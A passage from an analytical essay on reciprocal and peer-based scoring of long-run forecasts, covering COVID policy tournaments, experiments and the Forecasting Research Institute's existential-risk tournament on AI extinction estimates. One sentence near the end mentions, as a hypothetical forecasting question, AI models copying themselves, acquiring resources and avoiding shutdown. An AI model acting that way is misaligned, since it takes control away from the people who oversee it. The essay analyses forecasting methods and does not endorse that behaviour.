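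Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later studies of real interventions, and the results were mixed. A study of 114 European areas by Sharma and colleagues found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities, both of which fit the forecasts. Other studies found little evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths, and the forecasters had also ranked it low. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy.

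Karger and colleagues point out that their version of the order was stricter than most in the United States. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander suggests that the scientists measured what such orders add to other restrictions, while the forecasters estimated the orders' total effect. Both explanations are plausible, but if differences in definition can explain disagreement, then agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy. Alexander adds that forecasters could have matched the best study by finding it and reporting its results. Such a match would show that they are good at choosing sources, but not that they can estimate effects nobody has studied.

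### What forecasters admitted

After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Forecasters could give several reasons for doing so:

- Seven said their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.
- Five thought they could spot patterns in how others would answer.
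- Four suspected the other team of bias.
- Three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

Those who misreported estimated that their forecasts differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. Yet 15% of a forecast of 280,000 deaths is 42,000, more than the estimated effect of any single policy. The harm would be smaller if forecasters shifted their baseline and policy forecasts in the same direction, because subtracting one from the other would cancel much of the error. The survey doesn't show whether they did. Even so, more than a third of a small group of excellent forecasters admitted to the behaviour that critics of reciprocal scoring worry about, and others may have done it without admitting or noticing it.

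### Markets, films and marbles

Other researchers have tested related methods, though usually with small groups or artificial tasks. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams compared ordinary prediction markets with self-resolving markets, which settle at their own final price. Six people traded in groups of three over ten rounds, betting on the share of black balls in a virtual urn while receiving random draws from it. The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones, but almost all of this difference comes from one round in which an ordinary market went badly wrong. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014.

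The two researchers think that traders in a self-resolving market will take the question at face value because it is the only thing they can be sure everyone else is thinking about. One participant said there seemed to be nothing else to go on. This reasoning seems right for an urn but is less convincing for extinction, where traders could also coordinate on a famous estimate. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Self-resolving Information Markets* and found the two kinds of market practically equivalent in accuracy. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that very few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have known which kind of market they were in. Slamka and colleagues found in 2012 that three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, but their 78 participants did no better than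 chance on yes-or-no questions under those designs.

Court and colleagues (2018) asked 167 people to predict the box-office revenues of films in Australia and rewarded them for coming close to the median answer. They did better than random guessing but were much more accurate on another set of questions where the reward depended on the real outcome. Those questions may have been easier, and the study had no control group.

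But scoring people against each other's answers can produce less honest reports than not scoring them at all. In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested a simple form of peer prediction in which the same people played repeatedly. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than honest ones, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful. Honest reporting took no effort in this game, though, which favours the flat fee.

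Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) studied effort directly. Participants had to identify which of two boxes was the true one, and could draw marbles from it as clues if they first completed a tedious unpaid task. People who bet on the true answer did the most extra work, followed by those who bet on other people's answers and then those with no bet. More work led to more accurate answers. The researchers explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy, so the study gives cleaner evidence about incentives than the online experiment does.

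The most relevant result for existential risk may come from *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025), a study of unlikely events by Atanasov, Karger, Tetlock and others. According to the same review, scoring people against a crowd's forecast made them significantly more accurate than giving them no incentive, and worked about as well as Brier scoring. This suggests that such scores can motivate people even when probabilities are small, but the study tested proxy scoring, not two teams predicting each other. The review discusses only two experiments on reciprocal scoring itself, both by Karger and colleagues.

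### Finding good forecasters before the answers arrive

Scores based on other people's forecasts can also help organisers identify skilled forecasters early. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, it takes about 100 questions to separate skill from luck, which took nine months in that project. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence and other personal traits help predict accuracy when there is little past performance to judge by, but that past performance becomes the better predictor as it accumulates.

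Peer-based scores may help fill the gap. Himmelstein (2021) described two in a talk. One is the squared distance between a person's forecast f and the crowd's forecast c. The other is the Brier score the person could expect if the crowd's probability were correct. For a single yes-or-no event, the second score equals the first plus c(1 − c), which is the same for everyone on a given question. The two scores therefore rank people identically if everyone answers the same questions. If people choose their own questions, the expected Brier score favours those who pick ones on which the crowd is nearly certain.

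Scores of this general kind do well on past tournaments. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, found that their version was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) covers more than 1,000 people who forecast over 100 geopolitical events in six months. Scores calculated without the outcomes came close to the forecasters' true Brier scores.

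In 2023, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock combined real scores for resolved questions with peer-based scores for open ones. The combined scores predicted final accuracy better than past results alone, especially early on. But the peer-based scores alone were very good predictors in one dataset and barely useful in the other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* says the 2023 paper doesn't explain why.

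These studies provide little evidence about whether peer-based scoring makes people honest. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards, using forecasts from people who expected organisers to judge them against real events. The crowd's forecasts were close to the truth partly because its members were trying to predict it. If they had known that their scores depended only on closeness to the crowd, they might have answered differently.

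Under peer-based scoring, a forecaster also gets no credit for being right when the crowd is wrong. If the crowd says 10% and she says 60%, she gets the same poor distance score whether or not the event happens. If it happens, her Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the crowd's 0.81. This limitation matters little when the aim is to find generally competent forecasters, but it matters a lot when one of them may have noticed a danger the rest missed.

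### How far ahead the tests reach

All of these tests cover short periods. The urn markets lasted minutes, and the online experiment lasted less than four weeks. Questions in the geopolitical tournaments usually lasted a few weeks to several months. The COVID-19 tournament covered the longest period, with one forecast about five months ahead and another about seventeen.

Researchers can also check forecasts that look much further ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. But these forecasts predate reciprocal scoring by decades, so the results can't show whether it would have made them more accurate.

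In their 2022 agenda, Karger and colleagues argue that better forecasts could save a huge number of lives even if the improvement extends only one to five years ahead. Only one of the forecasts described here that people made under reciprocal scoring, and that could be checked against what happened, was for more than a year ahead. It was for COVID-19 deaths in 2021, and its median was barely a third of the number who had died by September.

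## What happened when it was used on existential risk?

In their 2022 agenda, Karger and colleagues planned to use reciprocal scoring in four ways. They would pair long-run questions with reciprocally scored ones, which they call *shadowing*, and hold persuasion contests in which teams write explanations meant to make other forecasters more accurate. Teams would also rank policies by how much each lowers a risk, and build *conditional trees*, which connect a distant outcome to earlier, observable events.

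One sample tree starts with whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030, continues with whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045, and ends with whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In the made-up numbers, such growth has a 45% chance if AI becomes good at programming and 10% if it doesn't. A tree that starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series is useless, because growth has a 15% chance either way. Karger and colleagues score a question by the gap between the average forecasts on its two branches, divided by the typical spread of opinion within a branch. This formula leaves out the event's probability, so a question about something nearly impossible can get an excellent score.

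The persuasion score is the average fall in readers' squared error after they read an explanation. Organisers need to know the outcome to calculate it, so they can't use it to judge who argued best about extinction by 2100. The measure for policies is the absolute fall in probability per dollar, so halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 counts a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000 at the same cost.

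Karger and colleagues also guessed how quickly forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. In their formula, the accuracy left at a horizon of t years is

initial accuracy × d^√t

They set d at 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring. A forecast 25 years ahead then keeps 24% of the initial accuracy under ordinary scoring and 59% under reciprocal scoring. They combined this with another guess, that earlier warnings are more useful because policies take time to work. Together, the formulas make forecasts most useful about six years ahead under ordinary scoring and about 24 years ahead under reciprocal scoring.

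They had no data for either value of d. They expected a difference because they thought people who learn their scores within days would feel more accountable and stick closer to the evidence. But forecasters learn from quick scores how their colleagues think, and it is much less clear that they learn anything about the world 25 years from now.

### Who was paid for what

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock, Karger and Josh Rosenberg run, tried shadowing and persuasion in the XPT. Tetlock's team had recruited for it under the agenda's name, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at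 what other teams had written.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explains what FRI rewarded:

| What participants gave | Reward |
|---|---|
| Short-run forecasts | Bonuses for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, due in 2024 and 2030 |
| Their own long-run forecasts of existential risk | None |
| Predictions of superforecasters' and experts' long-run forecasts | Bonuses for closeness to each group's answers |
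| Explanations and comments | Cash prizes, which teammates decided by voting |

FRI held the money for the accuracy bonuses in escrow. A post on the AI results by FRI and Rose Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized" through reciprocal scoring, but that is true only of the predictions of other people's forecasts. The extinction estimates that FRI published and emphasised were unpaid.

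This design avoids one of the problems with reciprocal scoring. A participant with unusual evidence could state her real belief in one answer and predict the conventional view in another, so she had no financial reason to move her own estimate toward the crowd's. According to Karger, she also had to predict what others believed rather than what they expected her side to say, which cuts short the endless second-guessing in the equilibrium model. The drawback is that participants earned nothing by thinking harder about their own estimates, unless this helped them predict other people's or write a better explanation.

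The persuasion contest also changed between the agenda and the tournament. In the tournament, teammates voted for the explanations they found useful, but a popular explanation doesn't necessarily make anyone more accurate.

### One percent or six

At the end of the tournament, the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at roughly 0.004%, so the experts didn't give higher numbers for every risk. Karger points out that asteroids have a long historical record from which to estimate a base rate.

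Months of argument did little to close the gap between experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the full report on the tournament, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". On AI extinction, the experts' forecast fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the difference in percentage points, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times as high. The change is hard to interpret because more experts than superforecasters dropped out, and the news may have changed minds as much as the discussion did.

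Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Quick reciprocal scores were supposed to counteract this habit. The XPT can't show whether they would, because forecasters weren't paid for the beliefs that failed to converge.

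Because the superforecasters and experts disagreed, the organiser's choice of reference panel can determine the answer under reciprocal scoring. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 3%. Her best answer is 1% if FRI scores her against the superforecasters and 6% if it scores her against the experts. This did no harm in the XPT because FRI also asked for her own belief, but an organiser who collected only the paid answers would get whichever estimate matched the chosen panel.

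The panel's makeup was partly accidental. Karger says three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real, while some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks. FRI recruited experts partly through its own professional networks, and Karger calls the result a convenience sample.

The incentive is also tiny at such low probabilities. If the prize is $100 minus $100 times the squared gap, a forecaster who says 3% loses 4 cents when scored against the superforecasters and 9 cents when scored against the experts. Someone who answers zero without thinking loses only 1 cent against the superforecasters. To make people work on such questions, an organiser would need to pay by rank or measure the gap on a logarithmic scale.

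Even with a fixed panel, the target can depend on how the organiser asks the question. FRI surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked again, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million. In a follow-up, FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. As of the 2024 interview, FRI hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters, who may be less suggestible. But if they respond even a little like the public, anyone paid to match their median has to predict how the questionnaire will affect their answers as well as what they think of the risk.

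### Better predictors, lower estimates

Within both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts thought catastrophe and extinction were less likely. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For AI, Hadshar and FRI compare the top fifth of predictors with everyone else.

| Median estimate | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
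|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The differences are large, particularly among the experts, though five people is a very small sample. One explanation is skill. People who score well at predicting others have tended to be more accurate on short-run questions, and someone who understands why others disagree with them may be a better judge. If so, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

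The other explanation is that people assume others think as they do, so those with typical views score well without special skill. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence for this, since the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. Squaring the errors may then widen the gap in scores. Suppose one person believes the risk of AI extinction is 20%, another believes it is 0.1%, and each predicts that the median forecast in both groups will match their own. The first misses the two medians by about 20 and 17 percentage points, and the second by about 0.3 and 3. The first person's total squared error is about 80 times as large, even though both used the same shortcut. On a logarithmic scale, most of that difference would disappear.

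Projection alone doesn't explain all the results, because it should make each group better than the other at predicting its own members' forecasts. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters may have real skill, or the experts, who came from several fields, may have had less of a common view to project. Hadshar and FRI suggest another possibility, that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. That would help them predict each other's answers, but it wouldn't make their forecasts of extinction more accurate.

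A fairer test would measure whether, among people with the same estimate of the risk, those who better predict others' forecasts also do better on questions that resolve.

### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), FRI reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. In 2022, Karger and colleagues had bet that superforecasters would win tournaments like this one.

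Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians showed no advantage over extending the trend.

The largest surprises were in AI. FRI looked at three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and at whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the four outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but faster AI progress would raise all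 four, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

The experts tended to expect fast technological progress, which made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

For every risk, FRI found a correlation close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The results therefore don't show that the people who were right about AI progress are also right about AI risk. The near-zero correlation is also mild evidence against the idea that people who predicted others well gave low estimates because they were more skilled. If those people were generally more accurate, accurate forecasters should have tended to give low estimates too.

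None of this tests the guess about decay rates. FRI used reciprocal scoring only for dates after 2030, so the 38 resolved questions show how well the forecasters did under ordinary scoring, but not what reciprocal scoring would have added.

### When the whole panel is wrong

The AI results show how reciprocal scoring can go wrong even if everyone on the panel is skilled and honest. A forecaster in 2022 might have thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was 50% likely. In an ordinary tournament with a $100 prize and squared penalties, reporting the superforecasters' 2.3% instead would have lowered her expected payment by $22.75. Under reciprocal scoring with the superforecasters as the panel, reporting her honest 50% would have lowered it by the same amount, so the better she understood the panel's mistake, the more confident she could have been that repeating it would pay more.

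Karger and colleagues recognised this danger in 2022, when they warned that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

A defender could reply that ordinary surveys suffer from the same bias, and that the XPT at least recorded people's own beliefs separately. That is a good defence of the XPT's design but a weaker one of reciprocal scoring itself, which penalises people for dissenting when an ordinary survey would not.

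Another possible reply is to choose a better panel. For AI, experts would have been a better target than superforecasters, and organisers could now recruit people who forecast AI progress well. But experts would have been the worse target for climate technology, and organisers know this only because those questions resolved. They could also correct the panel's median for its past errors, but that requires knowing whether people who underestimated test scores also underestimate the chance of extinction. Someone can expect very capable AI and still think it unlikely to kill everyone, and the lack of correlation in the XPT suggests that many participants held combinations of views like this.

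Perhaps the disagreement also matters less for decisions than it seems. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, FRI asked superforecasters to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, and they put nuclear risk first. These were unpaid opinions, and very different from the policy rankings of the 2022 agenda, but they suggest that people can agree on priorities while disagreeing tenfold about probabilities.

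### Looking for earlier evidence

A panel may be wrong about 2100, so one way to test its views is to find events in the next few years that would show who is right. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this for AI. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about what would change their minds on the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it happened or didn't.

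McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer. Unlike the score in the 2022 agenda, this measure accounts for how likely the event is. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). One of the best was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year.

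That question was nine times as informative but still not very informative, scoring 3.55% of the maximum possible. The best question, about an AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050, scored 6.34%. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

In the same interview, Karger describes a related FRI project that brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's typical estimate of the risk by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Even the best question resolving by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they thought this had only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030,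 so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

Conditional trees also depend on the forecasters' judgment. The eight raters, most of whom were sceptical about AI risk, had to predict how they would react to events that hadn't happened, and people may not react as they predict. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this from 2030, when the questions begin to resolve. They left out a safeguard proposed in the 2022 agenda, which was to have separate teams predict each other's answers on every branch. The raters reported only their own expectations, so they weren't rewarded for conformity, but they also couldn't be scored quickly.

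### What FRI did next

Since the XPT, FRI has relied more on surveys. Karger said in 2024 that it was surveying 100 experts on nuclear risk, might run another survey later, and would avoid another four-month online debate. Too many experts had dropped out of the XPT, and those who stayed had barely changed their minds, so their first answers were nearly as useful as their last.

In 2025, FRI announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly, along with work on eliciting low probabilities. It listed "incentivizing truthful long-run forecasts" among its earlier achievements, but did not say in the announcement how it will pay the new panel's members, or whether they will earn anything for predicting each other. FRI has therefore not publicly abandoned reciprocal scoring, but it has not shown that the method is still part of its standard practice either. In the 2024 interview,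 Karger said FRI still needed to research how to reward forecasts on questions that can't resolve.
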